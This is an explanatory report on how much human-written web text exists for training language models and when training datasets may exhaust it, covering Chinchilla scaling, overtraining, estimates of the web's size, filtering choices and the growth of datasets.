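# The stock of human-generated training data and when it will be exhausted

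## What training data is and why models need so much of it

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a chatbot writes its answers by choosing likely pieces one after another. Developers train the model by giving it an enormous amount of text, mostly from the public web, and adjusting it until its predictions fit what people actually wrote. The model picks up grammar and historical facts from this text, called its training data, instead of having them programmed in. People produced most of the text over decades and for other purposes, so the supply is finite and grows slowly, while training datasets have grown much faster. This raises the questions of how much such text exists, when the datasets will catch up with it, and what happens to the models then.

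Training happens in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of a large body of general text. Later stages teach it to follow instructions or to reason at length, and they need far less text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an Allen Institute for AI model with published data and methods, attributes over 90% of the compute to the base model. A shortage of text is therefore mainly a problem for pretraining.

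### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

A program cuts the text into pieces called tokens, which may be short words, parts of longer ones or punctuation marks. In *Will we run out of data?*, the main forecast from the research institute Epoch AI, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate that one token is about 0.8 of an English word, or 4 bytes of plain text. The figure depends somewhat on the program, and common ones yield between 0.2 and 0.5 tokens per byte. At 0.8 words per token, an 80,000-word novel is about 100,000 tokens, and a trillion tokens is about ten million such novels.

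An epoch is one full pass of training over a dataset. A model trained for two epochs on a dataset of 5 trillion tokens processes 10 trillion tokens, but people only have to write the 5 trillion unique ones.

A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn the text so far into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts them using a score called the loss, where lower is better. The loss at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the overall loss is the average over many positions. If the model gave the right token a probability of 1, the loss at that position is 0; at one in four it is 1.39, and at one in a hundred it is 4.6. After each batch of text, the training algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The loss that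 matters most for judging a model is its loss on text it has not seen before.

All of this costs arithmetic. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the algorithm works out the correction. A model with N parameters that trains on D tokens thus needs a training compute of roughly

C = 6ND

floating-point operations, or FLOP. A developer with a fixed number of chips for a fixed number of weeks has a fixed C, and can spend it on a large model that reads little or a small model that reads a lot.

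### The Chinchilla formula

Until 2022, developers mostly used extra compute to train larger models rather than to train on more data. They followed Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who found in 2020 that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

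Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reopened the question by training over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They also found a flaw in the earlier work. Developers shrink the size of the nudges over the course of a run, and Kaplan's group had used one schedule for all its models, whatever the length of the run. A loss measured partway through that schedule, before the nudges had become small, was higher than a run planned for that shorter length would have reached. The earlier work therefore underrated training on smaller amounts of data, and this error contributed to its conclusion that model size should grow faster than the dataset. To their own results Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula:

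L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of training. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because many sentences could continue in several ways. A/N^a is the added loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the added loss from training on only D tokens. The constants A, B, E, a and b come from the experiments and are specific to the kind of text and model used.

The published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart in the paper and fitted them again; the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their version is

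L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

Models need so much text because the exponent on D is small. Doubling the data removes only about 22% of the data penalty, and each halving of the penalty takes between six and seven times as many tokens. More data always reduces the penalty, but every further reduction takes more text than the last.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion with a model called Chinchilla, on which they spent about as much compute as Gopher had taken. It had a quarter of the parameters and read more than four times as many tokens. Putting both models into the corrected formula gives:

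| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Most of the loss is the part that no model can remove, so the small difference in loss is a larger share of the part that models can reduce. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%.

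### The square-root rule

The formula also gives the best split of a fixed compute budget, which the field calls compute-optimal. Replace D by C/6N, so that the loss depends on N alone, and look for the lowest point. It lies where

a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b

A model is compute-optimal when 1% more parameters would lower its loss by the same amount as 1% more tokens. Gopher was far from this point. Under the corrected constants, 1% more tokens would have lowered its loss nearly three times as much as 1% more parameters, while for Chinchilla the two effects are almost equal.

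Solving for D shows that the best number of tokens grows as C to the power a/(a+b), which is 0.49 with the corrected constants. The exponents a and b are nearly the same, and as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out, this near-equality is what keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters almost constant as models grow. The ratio is about 20. (The original, faulty constants implied about 70, which did not even match the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained; the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues removes the contradiction.)

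With D = 20N the rest is short. N is D/20, so C = 6ND becomes C = 6D²/20, and therefore

D = sqrt(20C/6)

For a training run of C = 10^26 FLOP, the formula √(20C/6) gives a dataset of about 18 trillion tokens, for a model of about 900 billion parameters. That much text is about 73 terabytes, or 180 million novels. The dataset grows with the square root of compute, so a run with a hundred times the compute would need ten times the text. Villalobos and colleagues use this formula to convert projections of compute into projections of dataset size.

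The ratio of 20 holds for dense models, in which every parameter works on every token. Many recent models are instead mixtures of experts, which consist of many sub-networks and pass each token through only a few of them, so only a fraction of the parameters is active at a time. Such models seem to need more text. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) sets its training lengths by a law for this design, D = 5.22·C^0.4905, which gives about 30 trillion tokens at 10^26 FLOP. That is a long extrapolation, but *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) also finds that, at fixed compute, adding experts raises the optimal number of tokens per active parameter. For a current model, 18 trillion tokens is probably somewhat low.

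### Overtraining

A compute-optimal model has the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but running the model also takes compute. It needs about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes, so a smaller model is cheaper to run. Developers therefore often train a smaller model on more text than the 20-to-1 rule prescribes. This is called overtraining, though the term doesn't imply a fault in the model. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes et al., 2024) gives the example of a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in its lifetime. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer, until it reaches the same loss, cuts the total compute for training and use by 17%.

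Overtraining uses more text, but the amount grows more slowly than the ratio of tokens to parameters. If a developer wants k times as many tokens per parameter, so that D = 20kN, and keeps C the same, then C = 6D²/(20k) and D = sqrt(20kC/6). This is sqrt(k) times the earlier answer, and the model is smaller by the same factor. For k = 5, the run needs sqrt(5), or 2.24, times as much data. At 10^26 FLOP, that means 41 trillion tokens instead of 18 trillion, for a model of about 410 billion parameters instead of 900 billion. Under the corrected formula, the loss is only 0.003 higher and the model takes less than half as much compute to run, so developers have good reason to overtrain while text is plentiful.

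Developers now train many models on far more data per parameter than would make the best use of training compute. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of published models, lists 20 for Chinchilla, 214 for Meta's Llama 3-70B and 400 per active parameter for DeepSeek-V3. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to 2025 among models that anyone can download. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 13 billion active parameters trained on 32 trillion tokens, or nearly 2,500 per active parameter, and a larger one with about 670. Dividing these ratios by 20 exaggerates the overtraining of mixture-of-experts models, because their optimum is higher, but their ratios are still well above it.

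Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models at ratios from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, though only their smallest model reached the highest ratio. The loss kept falling throughout that range, but more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios predicts, so the 0.003 above may be too optimistic.

Users of reasoning models now often let a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, which multiplies the computation needed to use it. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) included those attempts in the compute budget and found that the best model was then much smaller and trained on much more data. All the models tested had fewer than a billion parameters, so the result is better evidence for the direction of this shift than for any particular ratio of data to parameters.

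### From a raw crawl to a training set

The D in these formulas measures the training set, which is much smaller than the raw web crawl it comes from. The two main steps in between are deduplication, which deletes repeated copies, and quality filtering, which deletes text that would not help the model. *Olmo 3* reports starting with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Simple rules that removed spam, adult content, pages of unsuitable length and languages other than English left 38.8 billion. Two thirds of those were exact copies of others. Removing these, along with near-copies and boilerplate such as repeated headers and footers, left 9.7 billion documents, under 4% of the original number, containing about 8 trillion tokens.

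A small program then scored every page by how closely it resembled examples of good text, mostly questions with helpful answers, and the team drew more heavily on the high-scoring pages. Villalobos and colleagues note that there is no standard measure of quality. Under their working definition, one dataset is better than another of similar size if a model trained on it performs better. One developer may therefore discard a page that another uses for training.

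### Three meanings of "running out"

People who say that AI is running out of data may have any of three events in mind.

In one sense, the data is exhausted when a single training run becomes as large as the effective stock, which is all the text of a given kind after removing low-quality material and allowing for the value of training on it more than once. Villalobos and colleagues forecast that this will happen for public text, with 2028 as the median year. Outsiders can estimate both quantities, but training would not necessarily be disrupted in the year they become equal.

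A developer can also run out of good unused text much sooner, one kind at a time. The final mix for *Olmo 3* held 5.9 trillion tokens. The team wanted 152 billion tokens of good mathematical web pages but had only 34 billion, so it trained the model on them four or five times over. It used the educational code about three times. Yet roughly two thirds of the cleaned general web documents, billions of pages, went unused. How much text a developer has left depends on its crawlers, lawyers and standards, and most companies do not publish the amount.

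The third event, in which a lack of human text stops models from improving, is the serious one, and critics and enthusiasts alike call it the data wall. It does not follow from either of the others. If D stops growing, the term B/D^b in the formula stops falling, but a larger model still lowers A/N^a. In their summary of *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) calculated that with the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could still bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training before the curve flattened. The formula also assumes a fixed training method and kind of text, and developers can change both, for instance by using synthetic data, which is training text that a model has written or rewritten. The same group forecast that the stock would be fully used within the decade, but expected synthetic data, other kinds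 of data and more efficient training methods to keep progress going.

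## How the stock of public web text is estimated

Forecasting when training runs will use up public text requires an estimate of how much exists. Nobody has counted it directly, because search companies keep their indexes private and much of what people write online can only be read after logging in. In the 2024 revision of their forecast, Villalobos and colleagues therefore estimated the amount in two ways, one starting from the number of web pages and the other from the number of people who write online.

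### Counting pages

The page-based estimate covers the indexed web, the part that search engines list. It is a product of three numbers:

tokens = pages × bytes of plain text per page × tokens per byte

The number of pages is the hardest to find. Villalobos and colleagues used Google's index as a stand-in for the whole indexed web and estimated its size with a method van den Bosch and colleagues published in 2016. For example, if a word appears on one page in a thousand in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million results for it, then Google's index must hold about 250 billion pages, assuming the word is equally common there.

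A single word gives a poor estimate, since it may be rarer or more common in the index than in the sample. The group therefore used 100 "pivot words", spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from common to rare. They took the word frequencies from RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages, and the result counts from a Google service for programmers. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, but the estimates varied widely, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

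The other two numbers are easier. The average page in Common Crawl held about 6,100 bytes of plain text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021, and the group settled on 7,000. (The complete page is 10 to 20 times as large, because it also contains layout code and scripts.) At four bytes per token, the product is

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published median is somewhat higher, at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues gave each input a skewed probability distribution, drew values from all of them many times, and multiplied each set of draws, rather than multiplying the central values. Much of the difference probably comes from their range of 2 to 5 bytes per token, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is closer to 3 than to 4.

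### Counting writers

For the second estimate, the group used figures from the large online platforms to calculate that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They assumed that the average user writes the same amount every year, so each year's output is proportional to the number of people online. They modelled that number as world population multiplied by the share of people with internet access, which follows an S-shaped curve that passes 50% in 2016.

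Adding up each year's output gives a total of 3,100 trillion tokens, about ten times the output of 2024, with a 95% interval of 1,900 to 5,200 trillion. This covers the whole web, including posts and comments that search engines cannot reach.

Villalobos and colleagues tested the shape of their growth curve on monthly submissions to Reddit. An S-curve multiplied by exponential growth fitted the recent slowdown in submissions better than either did alone. This supports the way the model distributes writing across years, but not its estimate of the total amount, which would be twice too high if the 2024 figure were.

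### Common Crawl, Google's index and the whole web

Common Crawl supplies a third and much smaller figure. The organisation sends a program across the web about once a month and publishes everything the program collects. Most pages in each crawl are ones it has visited before. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages, of which 0.7 billion were at new addresses. *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reports 2.29 billion pages, of which 636 million were at new addresses.

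The size of the archive therefore depends heavily on whether one counts page captures or unique addresses. By 2024 it held more than 250 billion captures and 75 billion unique addresses. Villalobos and colleagues used the unique addresses, which gives 75 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4, or about 130 trillion tokens. By the same calculation, the new addresses of August 2026 added a little over 1 trillion raw tokens, about 1% of that total.

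The three totals differ mainly in how much of the web they cover. Common Crawl covers part of what Google indexes, which is itself part of what people have put online. The indexed web is estimated to be about four times as large as Common Crawl, and the whole web about six times as large as the indexed web. The page-based figures also count only text that was online when it was measured, whereas the user-based figure counts everything people have uploaded, including text since deleted. Villalobos and colleagues treat the whole-web estimate of 3,100 trillion tokens as an upper bound and base the rest of their calculation on the 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web.

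### From raw text to the effective stock

Two adjustments turn this raw figure into the effective stock. The first removes text that is too poor to train on. Villalobos and colleagues relied on two experiments by other groups. RefinedWeb is a version of Common Crawl filtered and deduplicated down to 5 trillion tokens, and models trained on it did better than models trained on hand-picked sources. Marion and colleagues (2023) started with web pages that ordinary filters had already cut to 20% of their original size. Their models did best on the better half of these pages, or 10% of the raw text, and adding the rest was no better than repeating that half. From this evidence, Villalobos and colleagues judged that a developer can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance.

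The second adjustment is for repetition. A model learns something from reading the same text again, though less each time, so a repeated dataset is worth as much as a somewhat larger one that the model reads once. In their summary of the work, Villalobos and colleagues put the gain at a factor of 2 to 5. With middle values for both adjustments,

510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 300 trillion tokens

The published estimate of the effective stock is 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Only about 100 trillion of these are unique tokens. The rest represents the added value of training on those tokens more than once.

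The table below lists the inputs and their stated ranges. The line above uses the middle values from the last two rows.

| Input | Middle value | Range | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | 100 to 1,200 billion | 12 |
| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes | 6,100 to 8,200 | 1.3 |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 2 to 5 | 2.5 |
| Share good enough to use | 20% | 10 to 40% | 4 |
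| Gain from repetition | 3 | 2 to 5 | 2.5 |

In 2022, the same group estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, roughly a thirtieth of its estimate two years later. The earlier estimate assumed a roughly even mix of web text and curated sources such as books and scientific papers, so the scarcity of curated text limited the total. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web text could do better than curated text, which removed this limit and raised the estimate fivefold. Allowing for repetition accounts for most of the remaining increase. Both changes reflect revised assumptions about what developers can do with text, not a new measurement of the web.

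### How good the page count is

The number of pages has the widest range in the table, and the scatter among the 100 words is not the only reason to distrust it. Google's result counts are estimates, and Villalobos and colleagues used counts from the service for programmers, which are about twice as high as those on Google's search page for the same words. With the lower counts, the index would have about 125 billion pages and the effective stock would be about 150 trillion tokens. The group also cites a 2024 article that puts the index at 400 billion documents, which would raise the effective stock to nearly 500 trillion tokens.

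Google also leaves out pages it considers worthless, and it may cap the size of its index to save money. Villalobos and colleagues expect the index to match the true indexed web only to within a factor of 2 to 5. These omissions matter less for training data than they seem to, because most pages Google rejects would probably fail a quality filter too.

The estimate could also be biased by its sample. It takes average page length from Common Crawl and word frequencies from RefinedWeb, which also comes from Common Crawl, so both numbers will be skewed if the crawler favours some parts of the web. Changes in word use over time have little effect, since the result moved by less than 10% when the group compared word frequencies from different years between 2013 and 2021. Language could matter more. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, but one observatory of online languages puts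 the share for the whole web at 20%. If that is right, the true total is up to 2.25 times as large as the estimate.

Duplicates, by contrast, probably make the estimate too high. The 10 to 40% is a share of deduplicated text, but the 510 trillion tokens come from a count of pages, and two pages at different addresses can carry the same article. No separate step removes such copies. The Olmo 3 team found that two thirds of its filtered documents were exact copies, and removing the same share here would cut the effective stock from 300 trillion to 100 trillion tokens. The true correction is probably smaller, because many of those copies must have been the same page collected in different months, which a count of unique addresses already excludes.

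### The choice of filter

The share of text that developers' filters keep varies much more than the table's estimate of the share worth keeping, which spans a factor of 4. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied several filters to the same random sample of Common Crawl text. A filter that keeps only English left 28% of the tokens. A reconstruction of the rules behind RefinedWeb, which also remove repetitive and badly formed pages, left 13%. The complete recipe for DCLM-Baseline, a widely used open dataset, also deletes duplicates and scores each page with a small program trained to recognise good text, and left 2.1%.

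Both recipes keep only English text, so part of this reduction is unrelated to quality. Of the English text, RefinedWeb's rules keep 46% and DCLM-Baseline's keep 7%. If a developer could apply equally strict rules to all languages, a starting stock of 510 trillion tokens and a factor of 3 for repetition would give an effective stock of about 700 trillion tokens under RefinedWeb's rules and 110 trillion under DCLM-Baseline's. Changing only the filter therefore covers most of the published interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

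Even a single filter can keep very different amounts of text, depending on where the developer sets the threshold. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of web pages that a program has scored for educational value. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a small model with a fully published training run, kept only the documents with a score of at least 3, about a quarter of the collection.

People do not agree on quality either. For *HPLT 3.0*, a very large collection of web text in almost 200 languages, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) asked fluent speakers to inspect samples of the cleaned documents. Of the two people who read Czech documents, one marked 34% as unnatural and the other 1%. The team acknowledges that the instructions for this category were vague, but a program that scores quality still has to learn from human judgement.

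Mohri and colleagues also asked whether developers need to filter at all. They trained models of different sizes on a raw sample of 670 million tokens and on five filtered versions of it, training each model until it stopped improving. They then compared the models' loss on three other collections of text, two of which are educational or synthetic writing and cleaner than the raw web. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse on the raw sample than on most of the filtered ones, however long it trained. From 330 million parameters upwards, the raw sample eventually gave the lowest loss. The larger models even improved when trained on added documents whose words the researchers had shuffled, apparently because shuffling preserves which words occur together.

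Mohri and colleagues briefly checked whether unfiltered text teaches falsehoods. They searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model classify them. Most documents neither supported nor contradicted the right answer, but those that supported it outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one.

Raw text gave better results than filtered text only with a great deal of compute, and the amount needed rose steeply with the size of the sample. For a model with a billion parameters, the raw version of the 670-million-token sample overtook the RefinedWeb version after about one epoch. With 2 billion tokens this took three epochs, and with 10 billion about ten. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this trend to a pool of 240 trillion tokens and found that dropping the filter would improve results at around 10^30 FLOP, some 2,000 times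 the compute of the largest training runs they knew of. The exact figure is not very reliable, because the extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in text and small random samples contain few duplicates.

The direction is more believable. Villalobos and colleagues treat the usable share as a fixed property of the web, but if Mohri and colleagues are right, it depends on the developer's compute. A developer should keep only the best pages when it has more text than it can process, and loosen the filter when it has more compute than text. The effective stock would then grow as training runs approach it in size, although each extra page would be less useful than the ones before.

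### The corpora that people have built

Published datasets provide a check on these estimates because their tokens have been counted. The largest raw dataset is DCLM-Pool, the source of the samples that Mohri and colleagues used. It contains 240 trillion tokens of text from all of Common Crawl before 2023. This is nearly twice the 130 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues give for Common Crawl, most likely because the pool includes repeated captures of the same pages. DCLM-Baseline, the filtered version, has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool.

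Other teams have filtered less strictly. RedPajama-v2, another cleaned collection of web text, has about 30 trillion tokens, according to *UltraX* (2026), a paper on editing training text automatically. HPLT 3.0 also has about 30 trillion, nearly half of them in languages other than English. Oepen and colleagues, who built HPLT 3.0, counted it and several other collections with one tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so that the sizes are comparable. By this count, FineWeb and its multilingual companion have 22 trillion tokens together.

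| Corpus | Raw material | Tokens after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text | 3.8 trillion, English |
| Olmo 3 web text | 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents | about 8 trillion, English |
| HPLT 2.0 | 4.5 petabytes of web archives | 3.9 trillion English, 7.2 trillion other |
| FineWeb and FineWeb2 | Common Crawl | 17 trillion English, 4.9 trillion other |
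| RedPajama-v2 | Common Crawl | about 30 trillion |
| HPLT 3.0 | 7.2 petabytes of web archives | 16 trillion English, 13 trillion other |

Some of these totals include many copies. FineWeb removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page that stayed online for years can appear many times. HPLT 3.0 also left duplicates between crawls in its English, Russian and Chinese text, because comparing all the crawls would have taken too much computation. Olmo 3 removed copies across its whole collection, which is probably one reason it has about half as much English text as FineWeb. The number of unique tokens in the largest corpora must therefore be well below 30 trillion.

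Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset, as *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes it, draws on 99 Common Crawl snapshots, keeps only English text and removes duplicates across all the snapshots. Scoring programs then sort the documents into five quality tiers, and developers can use only the top tiers or add lower ones when they need more text. Newer collections often reuse text from older ones. *OPEN-1B* uses 450 billion tokens, largely from DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, and does not remove the overlap between the two.

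These sizes fit the estimate for Common Crawl fairly well. Keeping 10 to 40% of its 130 trillion tokens would leave 13 to 52 trillion, and the larger corpora fall within this range, even allowing for many duplicates. The cleaned pages are also much shorter than the raw ones. A raw page of 7,000 bytes has about 1,750 tokens, whereas the average English document has about 900 in HPLT 3.0 and 700 in FineWeb. Some of the difference is probably menus and other boilerplate, so a filter that keeps a page still removes much of its text.

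Going from Common Crawl to the whole indexed web multiplies the estimated stock by four. Researchers cannot confirm this step from the corpora, because no open dataset contains anything close to the 100 trillion unique tokens that the estimate implies. To collect that many, a developer would have to crawl far more of the web than Common Crawl does, and the additional pages would have to be as good as those in the archive.

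### What the Internet Archive adds

One other large collection of web pages, held by the Internet Archive, is at least partly open to researchers. The Archive is a non-profit digital library that saves copies of the web with its own crawlers. In *A New Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies*, de Gibert, Nail and colleagues (2024) processed three of its large crawls and one Common Crawl snapshot. The three crawls yielded 213 terabytes of raw text, and the snapshot yielded 18 terabytes.

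Removing near-copies of documents deleted 70 to 80% of this text in the languages with the most data and about 40% in the smaller ones. To see how much of the remainder was new, de Gibert and colleagues looked at 96 million pairs of matching sentences, in English and another language, that they had also extracted for machine translation. On average, only 3.35% of the pairs were already in CCMatrix, a similar collection made from Common Crawl, and 15.72% were in ParaCrawl, another such collection. This suggests that the Archive holds a lot of text that earlier datasets missed, but it is weak evidence of how much, because two teams that search the same pages with different tools will also find different pairs.

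The next version of the dataset gives a better measure. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, started from 3.7 petabytes of Internet Archive crawls and 0.8 petabytes from Common Crawl. Common Crawl made up less than a fifth of the input but supplied about 60% of the final text. The Archive also saves many images and videos, and its main crawls yielded between an eighth and a quarter as much text per gigabyte as Common Crawl.

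The other 40% overstates what the Archive would add to a complete copy of Common Crawl, since Burchell and colleagues used only twelve full snapshots and small samples of the others. HPLT 3.0 allows a fairer comparison. It used 57 full snapshots, or about 3.9 petabytes, and 3.3 petabytes from the Archive. If the yields were the same as before, the Archive supplied between 10 and 17% of the text in HPLT 3.0. It would add even less to all of Common Crawl.

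In the data of Burchell and colleagues, the Archive provided more text than Common Crawl in Chinese, Persian and a few smaller languages. Common Crawl is evidently an uneven sample of the web, with the largest gaps outside English. Across all languages, however, the Archive's contribution of at most a fifth is small compared with the fourfold difference between Common Crawl and Google's index.

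## How fast training datasets have grown

In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens. Five years later Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion, about 120 times as many. Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's table of language models, and the last comes from *DeepSeek-V4*.

| Model | Developer | Date | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 0.3 trillion |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
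| Llama 2-70B | Meta | July 2023 | 2 trillion |
| Llama 3-70B | Meta | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 30 trillion, including images |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 16 trillion |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 trillion |
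| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 trillion |

Much of the increase came over a short period. Meta's datasets grew more than sevenfold in the nine months between Llama 2 and Llama 3, and Alibaba's grew from 3 trillion tokens in November 2023 to 36 trillion for Qwen3 seventeen months later. Every model after Qwen3 in the table has a smaller dataset than it does.

### Two published growth rates

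Epoch AI has published two estimates of how fast training datasets have grown. Villalobos and colleagues found that they grew 2.4-fold a year, while the page with Epoch AI's table gives a rate of 3.7-fold a year. Over five years, a dataset would grow about 80-fold at the first rate and nearly 700-fold at the second.

Villalobos and colleagues took about 80 large language models from papers published between 2010 and 2024 and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their dataset sizes. They left out models whose developers had not disclosed a dataset size, such as GPT-4. The 95% interval for the growth rate runs from 1.9-fold to 3.0-fold, so it excludes the higher rate of 3.7-fold. The table that accompanies the 3.7-fold rate has about 200 entries from September 2010 to August 2025, some of which are estimates.

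The choice of models probably matters more than the extra year. A model can enter Epoch AI's list of notable models because other researchers cite it often or because it beat the best previous result, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, and many early entries are small academic experiments. In 2017 the median language model in the table had a dataset of 2 million words, because researchers were comparing designs on small standard collections. By 2024 the median had grown nearly ninefold a year, to 7.6 trillion, while the largest dataset of each year had only doubled annually, from 130 billion to 18 trillion. A trend line through all the models therefore partly reflects the disappearance of small experiments from the list. Villalobos and colleagues included only large language models, which should bring their trend line closer to the growth of the largest datasets.

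The growth of computing power also supports the lower rate. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If developers kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, datasets would grow with the square root of compute, or 2.2-fold a year. For datasets to grow 3.7-fold a year, compute would have to grow almost 14-fold a year, or developers would have to keep raising the ratio. Many did raise it, but they can't do so indefinitely without making their models too small.

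In the first year after Llama 3, growth matched the lower rate almost exactly. Dataset size rose by a factor of 2.4, from 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 to 36 trillion in April 2025. At the higher rate, it would have reached 55 trillion. By mid-2026, the two rates would have led to about 100 trillion and 250 trillion tokens, both far more than the 33 trillion used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One developer's figure does not show how much text others used, but it provides no evidence that growth continued at either rate.

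### What a reported count includes

Developers sometimes report the unique tokens in a dataset and sometimes all the tokens that a model read. Our World in Data (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, describes its figures as counts of unique examples. Epoch AI's table lists 30 trillion tokens for both Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Each uses 17 billion parameters per token, so the formula C = 6ND turns their listed compute into the number of tokens they read:

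- Scout: 4.1×10^24 ÷ (6 × 17 billion) ≈ 40 trillion
- Maverick: 2.2×10^24 ÷ (6 × 17 billion) ≈ 22 trillion

If the shared dataset holds 30 trillion tokens, Scout trained on some of it more than once and Maverick never trained on all of it. Outsiders usually have to infer repetition from token counts like these, because Epoch AI's full database gives the number of epochs for only 22% of its 3,731 models.

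The units vary too. Villalobos and colleagues give 12 trillion tokens for Databricks's model DBRX, while Epoch AI's table lists 9 trillion. The ratio is exactly three quarters, a common conversion from tokens to words, so the table apparently gives some datasets in words. It also lists 1.5 trillion for the smallest Llama 2 model and 2 trillion for the largest, although the compute used to train each implies 2 trillion tokens. Mistakes of this size hardly affect a trend that spans several factors of ten, but they matter when comparing two recent models.

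Some token counts also include data other than text. Llama 4's 30 trillion training tokens include images, so its text dataset must be smaller than that. For some older image models, the table counts images instead of tokens.

The total of more than 32 trillion tokens counts human-written and machine-written text together. DeepSeek's developers filter out web pages that programs have generated in bulk from templates, but they also add what they call agentic data, which usually means records of a model carrying out tasks with software tools.

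A single count may also cover several stages of training. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on passages that gradually grew from about 4,000 tokens to a million, and the model's count of 33 trillion tokens covers every stage. The team gives priority to scientific papers and technical reports for the long passages. Good long documents are scarcer than web pages, and if a developer repeats them, the count rises without any new text.

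Repetition, images and synthetic data make a dataset's reported token count larger than the amount of unique human text it contains, so a model trained on 36 trillion tokens has probably used less than that from the stock of human text.

### Estimating the datasets of closed models

The largest entry in Epoch AI's table is 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. This would be four times as much as Qwen3 used. The table lists only 23 trillion for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model OpenAI released on the same day, and it is hard to see why OpenAI would have trained it on so much less text.

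The 150 trillion tokens listed for gpt-oss-120b should not count as a disclosed dataset size, because the figure seems to have been calculated from the model's compute and active parameters. Dividing the listed compute of 4.9×10^24 FLOP by six times 150 trillion gives 5.4 billion parameters, close to the 5.1 billion that the model uses for each token. If so, the calculation would count any compute that OpenAI used for later stages, such as teaching the model to reason, as compute used for training on more text. Epoch AI warns that some of its records rest on leaks, benchmark scores or statements as vague as "trillions" of data points.

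When developers disclose even less, outsiders have to estimate the compute first. Epoch AI describes three ways to do this. If the parameters and tokens are known, it counts the operations directly. Otherwise it multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the top speed of each chip and the share of that speed the run achieved, typically 30 to 50%. When too little is known about the hardware, it compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is public. This method is especially fragile because a developer with better training methods can reach the same scores with less compute.

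Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it is 90% sure the true value is within a factor of 3, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 31. The estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time.

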